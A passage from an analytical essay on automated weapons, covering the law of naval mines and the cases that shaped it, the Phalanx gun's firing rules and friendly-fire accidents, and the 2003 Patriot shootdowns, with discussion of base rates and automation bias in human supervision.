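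Truver calls the laws of naval mining clear but perhaps "honored more in their breach than observance". In April 2011, forces loyal to Muammar Gaddafi used inflatable boats to lay three mines about a mile off the Libyan port of Misrata, where aid ships were arriving. One mine drifted free. Truver judges that the operation broke five of the eight requirements in the US handbook, including those on giving notice, recording positions and dealing with mines that break loose. NATO had seen the boats and warned the port, which closed temporarily and cancelled two aid shipments.

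More often, nobody sees the minelayer, which makes the rules hard to enforce. In the summer of 1984, as many as 23 ships reported damage from underwater explosions in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Suez, though Truver thinks four of the reports were probably insurance fraud. It took about a year to establish that Libya had laid the mines.

### What the courts enforced

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters. The following month British forces swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 contact mines. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody, though it also found that the British sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

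The two countries were not at war, so the Court did not rely on the Hague convention. It based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which, as *Naval mines* notes, it called "even more exacting in peace than in war". A state could therefore be liable for failing to warn of a minefield that it might not have laid.

The second case concerned mines that the United States had laid in Nicaraguan waters in early 1984. In 1986 the Court found that the mining was an unlawful use of force and unlawfully interfered with peaceful commerce. It found separately that the United States had broken customary law by failing to disclose where the mines were. Here the Court did refer to the convention, holding that secretly mining waters open to other countries' ships violated the humanitarian principles underlying it.

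Both judgments made the duty to give notice much firmer than Article 3 had, but neither required a mine to identify its target. The Court was dealing with states that had failed to warn ships, so it didn't need to decide whether a properly announced minefield would be lawful if its mines could not distinguish a warship from a ferry.

A third case showed how hard it can be to prove in court who laid a mine. Iran sued the United States over attacks on its oil platforms, and the United States argued that it was responding partly to Iranian mines in the Persian Gulf, including one that nearly sank the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988. In 2003 the Court found the evidence that Iran had laid that mine highly suggestive but not conclusive.

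### The San Remo Manual and Sweden's proposals

In 1995 a group of lawyers and naval experts published the *San Remo Manual*, an unofficial restatement of the law of naval warfare. Letts draws four principles on mines from it. States may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose. They must keep some control over the mines, or be able to make them safe if they lose control. They must announce minefields, and record where the mines are so that someone can clear them later.

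These principles aren't limited to contact mines. The first is also broader than Article 2, because it requires a legitimate military purpose, while Article 2 prohibits minelaying only when the sole aim is to stop trade. The other three still concern control, notice and clearance. Letts bases the obligation to distinguish between ships on the general law of armed conflict, particularly the duty of distinction.

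Commentators disagree about whether that law fully applies to mines at sea. The main modern treaty on protecting civilians in war, Additional Protocol I of 1977, applies its rules on attacks to sea warfare only where that warfare may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. A fishing crew at sea seems to fall outside that wording. Letts cites Michael Bothe, who concluded that the protocol doesn't regulate naval mines, and Elmar Rauch, who feared that it did and that naval staffs would find it almost impossible to plan effective mining within its rules. Letts argues that much of the protocol's protection for civilians is now customary law and therefore binds navies. This view is more persuasive because it would be odd if a fisherman lost the protection of distinction by leaving the harbour.

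A modern treaty could have settled the point. Sweden, which had not signed the 1907 convention, made several proposals for a protocol on naval mines under the UN convention on conventional weapons. *Naval mines* reports that the proposals attracted little international support and went no further. In 1997, by contrast, many states agreed to ban anti-personnel land mines in the Ottawa Convention. The 1907 convention remains the only treaty that deals directly with mines at sea.

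Some of the reasons probably haven't changed since 1907. Truver estimates that more than 60 navies hold naval mines, which are still cheap compared with the ships they threaten. The mine that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts* cost about $1,500 and did some $96 million of damage.

### Substitute or licence?

The convention can be read as the best available substitute for discrimination. The delegates could not make a contact mine recognise a trawler, but they could require it to disarm itself when it drifted. For preventing the harm China described, that is nearly as good, because a disarmed mine is safe for any boat that touches it. The rule also does not depend on anyone's motives, and later courts and manuals built on the duties to warn of mines and to clear them.

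On the opposing view, the convention let governments keep an indiscriminate weapon in exchange for modest promises. Higgins calls the convention "wholly unsatisfactory" and prefers the principles of the French jurist Albert de Lapradelle, who wanted to keep moored mines off the high seas and ban blockade by mines. A warship enforcing a blockade can stop and search a merchant ship, then seize it or let it go, but a mine can only blow it up and so, in Lapradelle's words, replaces capture with death. Notice of a minefield reduces the number of ships that run this risk but doesn't protect a ship that enters by mistake.

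However, the treaty did not make mines lawful, since no earlier treaty had forbidden them. Britain also declared when signing that an act was not legitimate merely because the convention did not prohibit it. The more serious criticism is that the delegates could have achieved more with the technology they had. Limits on where mines could be laid and a deadline for replacing old ones did not require sensors that could recognise ships. Both proposals received more votes for than against, but failed because too many delegations abstained or stayed away.

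The first view is therefore right, at least on paper, about drifting mines, which had killed the fishermen. It is much weaker for moored mines that stay in place. For these, the convention provides fishing boats with a warning, which may not arrive, and a general promise of precautions. Any stronger protection has to come from the duty of distinction, which applies to the officers who choose the mine, its settings and its location.

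## How does a close-in weapon decide to fire, and why has it hit friends?

In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-designed anti-ship missiles. Until then, navies had mainly planned their air defences against piloted aircraft, according to Robert Stoner's 2009 history of the Phalanx gun on the reference site NavWeaps. Warships had little protection against small, fast missiles flying low over the water. The Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, was one response. It is a radar-guided gun that can find a target, assess it and fire without a further human command.

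Navies automated this weapon because there is little time to stop an incoming missile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, says that less than a minute passes between first detecting such a missile and engaging it. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a peace research institute in Stockholm, found 49 weapon systems that can attack without an operator's direct involvement. Most protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles.

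### Three tests of motion

Stoner lists three tests that the Phalanx software applies to each contact, in this order:

1. Is the contact getting closer to the ship? The software discards anything that is moving away.
2. Could the contact turn and hit the ship? The software works this out from its speed and its heading relative to the ship.
3. Is its speed between a set minimum and a set maximum? The operator can adjust both limits by hand.

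In automatic mode, the gun fires at any contact that passes all three tests once it is close enough. This includes friendly aircraft, because Phalanx does not recognise identification friend or foe (IFF) replies. SIPRI describes IFF as uncommon on close-in weapons, though the Dutch Goalkeeper gun reportedly has it.

The public evidence for these tests is more limited than their repetition across sources suggests. SIPRI gives almost the same list but cites Stoner for it, so it isn't independent confirmation. The US Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021), confirms that the gun automatically detects, evaluates and engages missiles and fast aircraft, but it doesn't list the tests.

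The two lists also differ on the second test. SIPRI's version requires the contact's predicted path to hit the ship, while Stoner's requires only that the contact could still turn and hit it. A jet due to pass half a mile behind the ship fails SIPRI's test but passes Stoner's. Stoner's test covers missiles that swerve late, but also many more aircraft that are only passing by.

Unlike a mine's target profile, the Phalanx profile describes only how a contact moves, not what it is or who owns it. It therefore works only as long as few harmless things move like a missile.

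### Five contacts

The table shows the results the three tests would give for five imagined contacts. It uses Stoner's version of the second test and assumes that the operator has set the speed limits for missiles and fast aircraft.

| Contact | Getting closer? | Could turn and hit? | Speed within limits? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target |
| Chaff cloud | Only if wind or the ship's own course closes the gap | Possibly, judged by heading alone | No, too slow | Ignored |
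| Falling wreckage | Yes | Yes, judged by heading and speed | Yes, until it slows | Target for a few seconds |
| Friendly jet returning to its carrier | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it slows to land | Target for part of its approach |
| Light aircraft in distress | Yes, if the pilot heads for the ship | Yes | Probably not | Probably ignored |

The missile is the case that the designers had in mind, and it passes easily.

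Chaff is a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that a ship releases to lure missiles away. Once it is drifting on the wind, it moves far too slowly to count as a missile, so the third test should exclude it.

Wreckage is harder to rule out as a threat. When the gun breaks up a missile, the pieces have no working controls but keep most of their speed and direction. Because the tests measure only motion, the pieces can still briefly register as an attack.

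A friendly jet counts as a target under the rule for as long as it flies fast. When it is about to land on a carrier, it may have slowed to a quarter of a missile's speed, which could put it below the rule's minimum, but a few minutes earlier it was flying much faster. Its safety therefore depends on measures outside the rule. The crew can keep the gun out of automatic mode while aircraft are returning, or route the aircraft away from armed ships.

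The light aircraft survives because it is slow. The rule does not account for civilians or emergencies, so a slow aircraft carrying explosives would also escape. If the operator lowers the minimum speed to catch slow attackers, the gun will also target the pilot in distress. SIPRI notes that air defence crews generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the system fires only where it is safe. That helps airliners on regular routes, but a pilot looking for somewhere to ditch has probably left the planned route.

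### *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima*, 1989

An engagement can go wrong because the wrong contact meets the rule's criteria, or because someone lets the weapon apply the rule in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The first fatal case of a Phalanx hitting another ship involved both errors.

On 11 October 1989, the US cargo ship *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit the drone and then, apparently in automatic mode, fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship *Iwo Jima*, which was also in the exercise. They killed the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured a petty officer.

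The drone was falling wreckage, the third contact in the table. According to NavWeaps, the software counts a target as destroyed when it disappears from the radar or when its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. A damaged drone that is still falling may do neither for a few seconds.

Firing again at a target that has already been hit can make sense, because wreckage can kill. In February 1983, the frigate *Antrim* destroyed a drone with its Phalanx at close range. The debris bounced off the water and hit the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor. A rule to ignore wreckage would have spared Kirtley but left ships exposed to accidents like the *Antrim*'s.

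The rule's larger gap is that none of its three tests checks what lies beyond the target. Stoner reports that the software and mechanical stops keep a Phalanx from firing into its own ship. The *Iwo Jima* had no such protection and depended on the people running the exercise to keep it out of the line of fire. They were responsible for that part of the failure, because they could have foreseen that the gun might follow a falling drone down to the level of another ship's bridge.

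### *Jarrett* and *Missouri*, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, three American warships and a British one were shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait when an Iraqi shore battery fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The battleship *Missouri* released chaff. The frigate *Jarrett*, two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Most bounced off and left dents, but one went through thin metal and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt, according to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. A missile from the British destroyer *Gloucester* brought down the Silkworm.

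The department calls this a malfunction but says only that it happened "for some reason". The published tests partly support that description, since drifting chaff should be too slow to qualify as a target. But chaff moves faster just after launch, and the gun's speed limits that day are not public. The equipment may have failed to apply the rule, or it may have applied the rule correctly to something that briefly fitted it. The two faults would need different repairs, and the public record doesn't show which occurred.

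Whoever put the gun in automatic mode is hard to blame, because a real missile was in the air and the ship could have been lost while an operator checked each contact. The mistake, if there was one, was using that mode with a friendly ship within range of the bullets. Moving the ships farther apart would have reduced the risk of hitting the friendly ship without slowing the gun's response.

The army's land version of Phalanx fires ammunition that destroys itself in flight, so that live rounds don't come down on friendly people and buildings. This doesn't change the rule for when the gun fires, but it makes mistaken firing less dangerous.

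### *Yugiri* and the A-6, 1996

The third case happened in manual mode. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise more than 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a radar-reflecting target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* to shoot at. The *Yugiri*'s Phalanx shot down the aircraft. Both crew members ejected, and the *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes. The Spokesman-Review reported that the pilot needed surgery for facial cuts and the other airman had only grazes.

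A Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. It found that the officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The weather was clear. But according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the exercise was meant to test how quickly the crew could respond. They therefore had a reason to hurry.

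The rule did not cause the order to fire, but it did not prevent it either. In manual mode, the software applies its tests and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator decides. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial Aviation Safety Network entry, describes the A-6 as flying low at 340 knots and approaching the ship. If that is right, the aircraft probably passed all three tests, and the target behind it would have too. Only a person could know which of the two was meant to be shot at.

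Accounts of the distance between the aircraft and its towed target vary widely. TWZ gives a figure of about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was 100 metres long. The two would be easy to confuse at 100 metres, but if they were 2.5 miles apart, the crew could have waited for the aircraft to pass.

This kind of error is older than Phalanx. In 1967, on the destroyer *Halsey Powell*, where Stoner served, the radar aiming a conventional gun locked on to a target's tow cable and began to follow it towards the towing aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along, and the aircraft's crew immediately called off the exercise.

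Adding IFF, the obvious remedy, would have helped in at most one of these three cases. The *El Paso*'s gun was firing at a drone and the *Jarrett*'s at a chaff cloud, and the friendly ships were in the way. IFF might have marked the A-6 as friendly, but the ship's crew were expecting an American aircraft towing a target and might have ignored the reply. IFF also has faults, as the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 showed.

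### *Stark* and *Gravely*: leaving the gun off

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. One failed to explode but spread burning fuel through the ship, and the other struck the crew's quarters. Thirty-seven sailors died and 21 were wounded. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode and never fired.

An Exocet flying at a ship fits the three tests almost exactly, and the *Stark*'s close-in weapon might have stopped the missile if the crew had not switched it off. The weapon missed the threat entirely because of that decision about when the rule should apply. The United States was not a party to the war between Iran and Iraq, the crew was not expecting an attack, and the ship's decoy launchers were not armed either. The false engagement was a human error by the Iraqi pilot, and Iraq apologised and paid compensation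 for what it called a mistake.

The gun might have hit both missiles, though nobody can show that it would have. In standby mode, it had no chance of doing so.

More people died on the *Stark* than in all the Phalanx accidents described here, which together killed two. This makes a strong case for automatic mode when missiles may be coming, but it doesn't show that ships should use it all the time. The accidents happened during exercises or a brief engagement, while the *Stark* was on patrol in a busy gulf where most aircraft were harmless. A gun left in automatic mode there for months would have had many more chances to hit a friendly or neutral aircraft. To compare the risks, a navy would need to know not only the number of disasters but also how many hours its guns spent in each mode and how many harmless contacts passed the tests during those hours.

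On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. It came within about a mile of the American destroyer *Gravely*, perhaps five seconds from impact, before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Nobody was hurt and the ship was undamaged. If the gun had still been in standby, the crew would have had almost no time to change its mode, let alone assess the contact.

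Choosing a mode therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing the length limit for the weapon in the bay. Standby mode prevents all false engagements by the gun but stops no missiles. Automatic mode gives the most protection against missiles, but only the three tests keep the gun from firing at anything else. Manual mode falls between the two. It takes some seconds longer than automatic mode and improves on the rule only if the operator notices when the recommendation is wrong. The *Yugiri*'s gunnery officer did not notice, though that one case doesn't show whether operators usually do.

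A commander can match the mode to the situation. Automatic mode carries little risk far out at sea, when missiles are likely and no friendly aircraft are nearby. It is far more dangerous beside a carrier that is recovering its jets, or in an exercise with other ships close by. The software cannot detect this difference because it applies the same three tests in both places.

### Small boats and the surface mode

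On the open sea, an object's motion is a tolerable guide to what it is. Very few things fly low and fast straight at a warship, and most that do are missiles or military aircraft. The crew usually knows where its own side's aircraft are. Airliners also fly fast, but usually high and on known routes.

Small boats have no such distinctive motion. In a strait or near a port, fishing boats, ferries and pilot boats approach warships all day. Almost any boat nearby could turn and hit the ship, so the second test rules out very few. The third test is little better, because an attacker may approach at the speed of a fishing boat and a harmless speedboat may be faster than both.

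A low base rate, meaning that real threats are a small share of everything the weapon observes, makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 small boats pass a warship, two of them are attackers, and a minimum-speed rule catches both attackers while excluding nine in ten of the harmless boats, which is a generous assumption. About 100 harmless boats would still qualify, so about 50 of every 51 boats the weapon fired on would be harmless. Against missiles in the open sea, a rule with the same accuracy could do very well because there would be so few harmless contacts.

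Early versions of Phalanx had little ability to engage surface craft. The US Navy added a surface mode in Block 1B, which was first installed in 1999 on the frigate *Underwood*. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* explains that this version has an infrared sensor for detecting small boats and low, slow or hovering aircraft such as helicopters. The Navy's fact file also lists drones. A rule built around missile speeds tends to miss all of these contacts.

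The sensor also gives an operator a picture, which they can use to identify a boat before choosing it as a target. This fits the fact file, which describes the gun as automatic against missiles and high-speed aircraft, and separately lists small craft, helicopters and drones as threats that the added sensor helps to counter.

An operator is practical here because boats are slow. A missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds, while a boat doing 40 knots takes a minute and a half. In that time a person can look at the picture, radio the boat, fire a warning shot and see whether the boat turns away. Operators of electrically fired harbour mines had a similar advantage.

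The camera still shows only how a boat looks and behaves. It may show fishing nets, a mounted gun or people waving, but it can't show what is under a tarpaulin or why the crew hasn't answered the radio. At night, an infrared picture shows mostly the heat of the engine and the people aboard.

SIPRI reports that the land version of Phalanx engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also engage fast attack craft. It suggests the land version is more limited because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land. A crowded strait has much of that risk too.

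## What did the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about broad target classes?

The US Army has used the Patriot missile system since the early 1980s to defend troops and bases from air attack. Its radar tracks objects in flight, and its software sorts the tracks into classes, each with its own target profile. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles, which fall on their targets from high altitude, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on an enemy radar's transmissions. Unlike Phalanx, Patriot also checks for an IFF reply, which should make it better at sparing friendly aircraft. Yet it shot down two friendly aircraft during the US-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew.

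In both cases Patriot fired at what it had classified as a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reports that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. It was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent. Both airmen died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

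The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply, so they fired. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the British inquiry, they had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation reached the same conclusion and found no negligence.

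### A profile for the whole world's missiles

Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The British board concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

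This was a mistake in the specification. The software applied the criteria as written, but they covered far more than the missiles Iraq was known to have. Adding a missile type to the list can widen the profile and put more friendly aircraft at risk, but it protects the battery only if the enemy has that type. Combining types in one profile can widen it further. Suppose one missile dives steeply at high speed and another approaches slowly at a shallow angle. A profile with one range for speed and one for angle, each wide enough for both missiles, also admits slow, steep descents that neither missile makes. Patriot's actual criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they had this particular flaw.

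The war gave little support to the main argument for a broad profile, which is that a narrow one depends on good intelligence. If Iraq had secretly bought a missile that was not on the list, a battery with a narrow profile might have ignored it until it hit. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles, one was against an aircraft that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile, and one was against the Tornado. The anti-radiation profile therefore produced only one engagement in the whole war, the mistaken one against the Tornado, and a tighter version would not have prevented any of the nine successes.

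The crew were poorly placed to notice that the profile was too broad. The British board found that their training had focused on generic threats and covered too little about Iraq's own weapons or how to recognise false alarms. An army information paper from September 2003, Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, described general knowledge of Patriot's start-up data and their effect on the air battle as "minimal". It also found that Patriot sites in different countries had not told one another about the anomalies they were seeing.

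### Why nobody recognised the Tornado

A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. The crew had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

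Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. A failed power supply might have prevented the Mode 1 reply too, but the board still thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The flight procedures also didn't account for the Patriot positions, and the Tornado followed the published speeds and heights into a battery's range.

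If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British board says they had about a minute, which might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery.

The American investigators stressed the aircraft's IFF failure. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the wide criteria and the rules of engagement had also contributed. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because some IFF equipment will fail over tens of thousands of flights, and a profile that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility makes each failure dangerous. The battery had no other working way to identify the aircraft that night. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that air defences cannot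 do their job without friendly aircraft flying within range, so they need a second way to identify aircraft when the main one fails.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery south of Najaf, in Iraq, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. Fox News reported that the radar had locked on to the aircraft. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. If the pilot fired because of the lock-on, the pilot made an error much like Patriot's by treating a sensor reading as evidence of identity.

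After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, heading back to their carrier. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and a command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. Military investigators said the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two Patriot launches, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

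*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false track and there was no missile. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which uses its own sensor in the last part of its flight, searched for a missile and found White's aircraft instead.

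The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire and whether the radars had been tracking White at all. Interference is at least plausible, since the army said in its history of the campaign that interference could have contributed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. If Hawley is right, the F/A-18 never matched the ballistic missile profile, and a narrower profile might not have saved it. The Tornado shootdown is therefore much better evidence against broad target classes. The F/A-18 shootdown shows the separate danger that two sensors can agree and both be wrong.

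### Two in 41,000 and two in eleven

Coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) between 19 March and 18 April, according to Dudney (2003), in *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers*, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 41,000. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is 1 in 20,500, which sounds very safe, but those two were 18 per cent of the 11 American Patriot engagements.

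Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that Patriot would shoot down a given friendly flight, and the second is the chance that a target Patriot fired at was friendly. They differ because of the base rate. Friendly flights outnumbered the nine enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small error rate produced two false engagements alongside nine correct ones.

The table shows how the second figure changes with the conditions. Only the first row is real, and every row assumes that Patriot engages all the missiles.

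| Case | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Expected false engagements | Share of engagements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Half the error rate | 41,000 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| A tenth of the flights | 4,100 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| A hundred times the missiles | 41,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The last row is closest to the war that Patriot's automatic mode suited. The Defense Science Board says that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system whose operators trust the software, but that this was a poor match for Iraq. To get false engagements down to 1 per cent of the total in Iraq, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties, some 22 times better than it achieved. (Choosing the threshold at which a weapon fires is a separate problem.)

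The number of sorties is only a rough measure of the opportunities for Patriot errors. Some flights never came near a battery, others passed several, and each battery could observe the same aircraft many times. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per observation was far lower than 1 in 20,500. The sortie total also leaves out helicopters, according to Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003).

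However, the figure of 1 in 20,500 may understate the risk to pilots, because the sortie count includes the 16 days after White's death on 2 April, when Patriot fired no more missiles. If the flights were spread evenly over the period, about 20,000 took place by 2 April, and the rate until then was closer to 1 in 10,000. The 18 per cent figure is also fragile, since one more shootdown would have raised it to 25 per cent and one fewer would have lowered it to 10 per cent.

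### The case for Patriot

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and calls the overall missile defence "a substantial success". The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims success in all nine engagements and says that the system "undoubtedly saved many lives". It probably did, since the missiles were heading for places worth defending, but nobody can know how many people they would have killed.

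The Arms Control Association reports that Iraq launched at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, 14 of which Patriot did not engage. Of those 14, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The army gave no official explanation for the other nine, although it implied that at least three were not heading for anything important.

Patriot shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low under power and can look like aircraft on radar. A profile broad enough to include cruise missiles might have put more friendly aircraft at risk. So Patriot could define one kind of missile too broadly and still miss another kind altogether.

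The successes justify having Patriot in Iraq, but not the anti-radiation profile, which contributed to none of them. They also don't excuse the lack of preparation for false engagements, because there had been warnings. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint exercise in March 2000, and that more simulated attacks on friendly forces followed in April 2002. The Defense Science Board adds that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed the problem.

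### The remedies

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4 and adding protections such as safe return corridors, which are agreed routes home for friendly aircraft. A corridor gives a battery a reason to hold fire that doesn't depend on the aircraft's equipment. It is less useful if an enemy missile can follow the same route.

The board also wanted air defence systems to share their tracks, because a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Finally, it called for operators to have more control over engagements, supported by new software, displays and training. Better IFF and shared tracks would help with identification, and more operator control would give people a chance to catch a bad classification. None of these changes would narrow an overly broad profile, which was the problem the British board had raised.

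The quickest response came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the danger to aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission. After the restriction, there were no more missiles for Patriot to engage. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

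By December 2004 the army had added satellite radio links at battalion command posts and software to improve classification, but it did not say whether the software narrowed the anti-radiation profile. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

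Later tests were less encouraging. The army wrote a major software update to address the problems seen in Iraq, but Hawley reports that simulated fratricides remained "all-too-frequent" when soldiers tested it. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the army had added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. (His study of the crews belongs with the question of human supervision.)

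Progress on sharing tracks has been slow. In 2005 the plan was for Patriot to become MEADS, a better-connected system, by about 2015, but DOT&E reports that the army was still testing Patriot interceptors with a new air defence network in late 2015 and 2016. In those flight tests the interceptors engaged cruise and ballistic missile targets, which is a different task from recognising a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed.

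Friendly fire still brings down aircraft in other ways. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). All six aircrew survived. Early press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a missile battery (The Aviationist 2026, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*). On 4 December an American F-16 crashed in the Middle East after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, and its pilot ejected (Phillips 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*).

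## Does a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

People often propose keeping a "human in the loop" for weapons that misidentify targets, so that the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could have withheld approval, but they accepted the software's classification and launched.

### The tasks left to Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot units had come to shoot down friendly aircraft. Vane already suspected that operators had an "absolute trust in automation" and weren't taking in what their screens showed. John Hawley and others at the laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

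Hawley traces the problem to decisions made years before the war. As engineers automated more of Patriot, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it. The designers expected operators to "take care of" whatever the software could not handle, but paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them. Recognising a misclassified aircraft was one of these tasks, and probably one of the hardest.

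A series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, so the army had good reason to prepare crews for such errors. Software updates did not fully fix the problem, and neither operator training nor the units' written procedures covered it. An operator unaware that the system can mistake an aircraft for a missile has little reason to doubt a missile symbol.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made crews even more confident. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills", and crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. The army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

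Hawley calls the result automation bias, or over-reliance on automation. People with this bias monitor the machine poorly and tend to do whatever it recommends. Hawley avoids putting too much blame on the operators, who did what the army had trained them to do.

An operator with this bias can look competent for a long time. In 2003, someone who approved every American Patriot engagement would have been right nine times out of eleven and would never have delayed an interception. Such an operator catches none of the software's mistakes, but nobody is likely to notice until the system targets a friendly aircraft.

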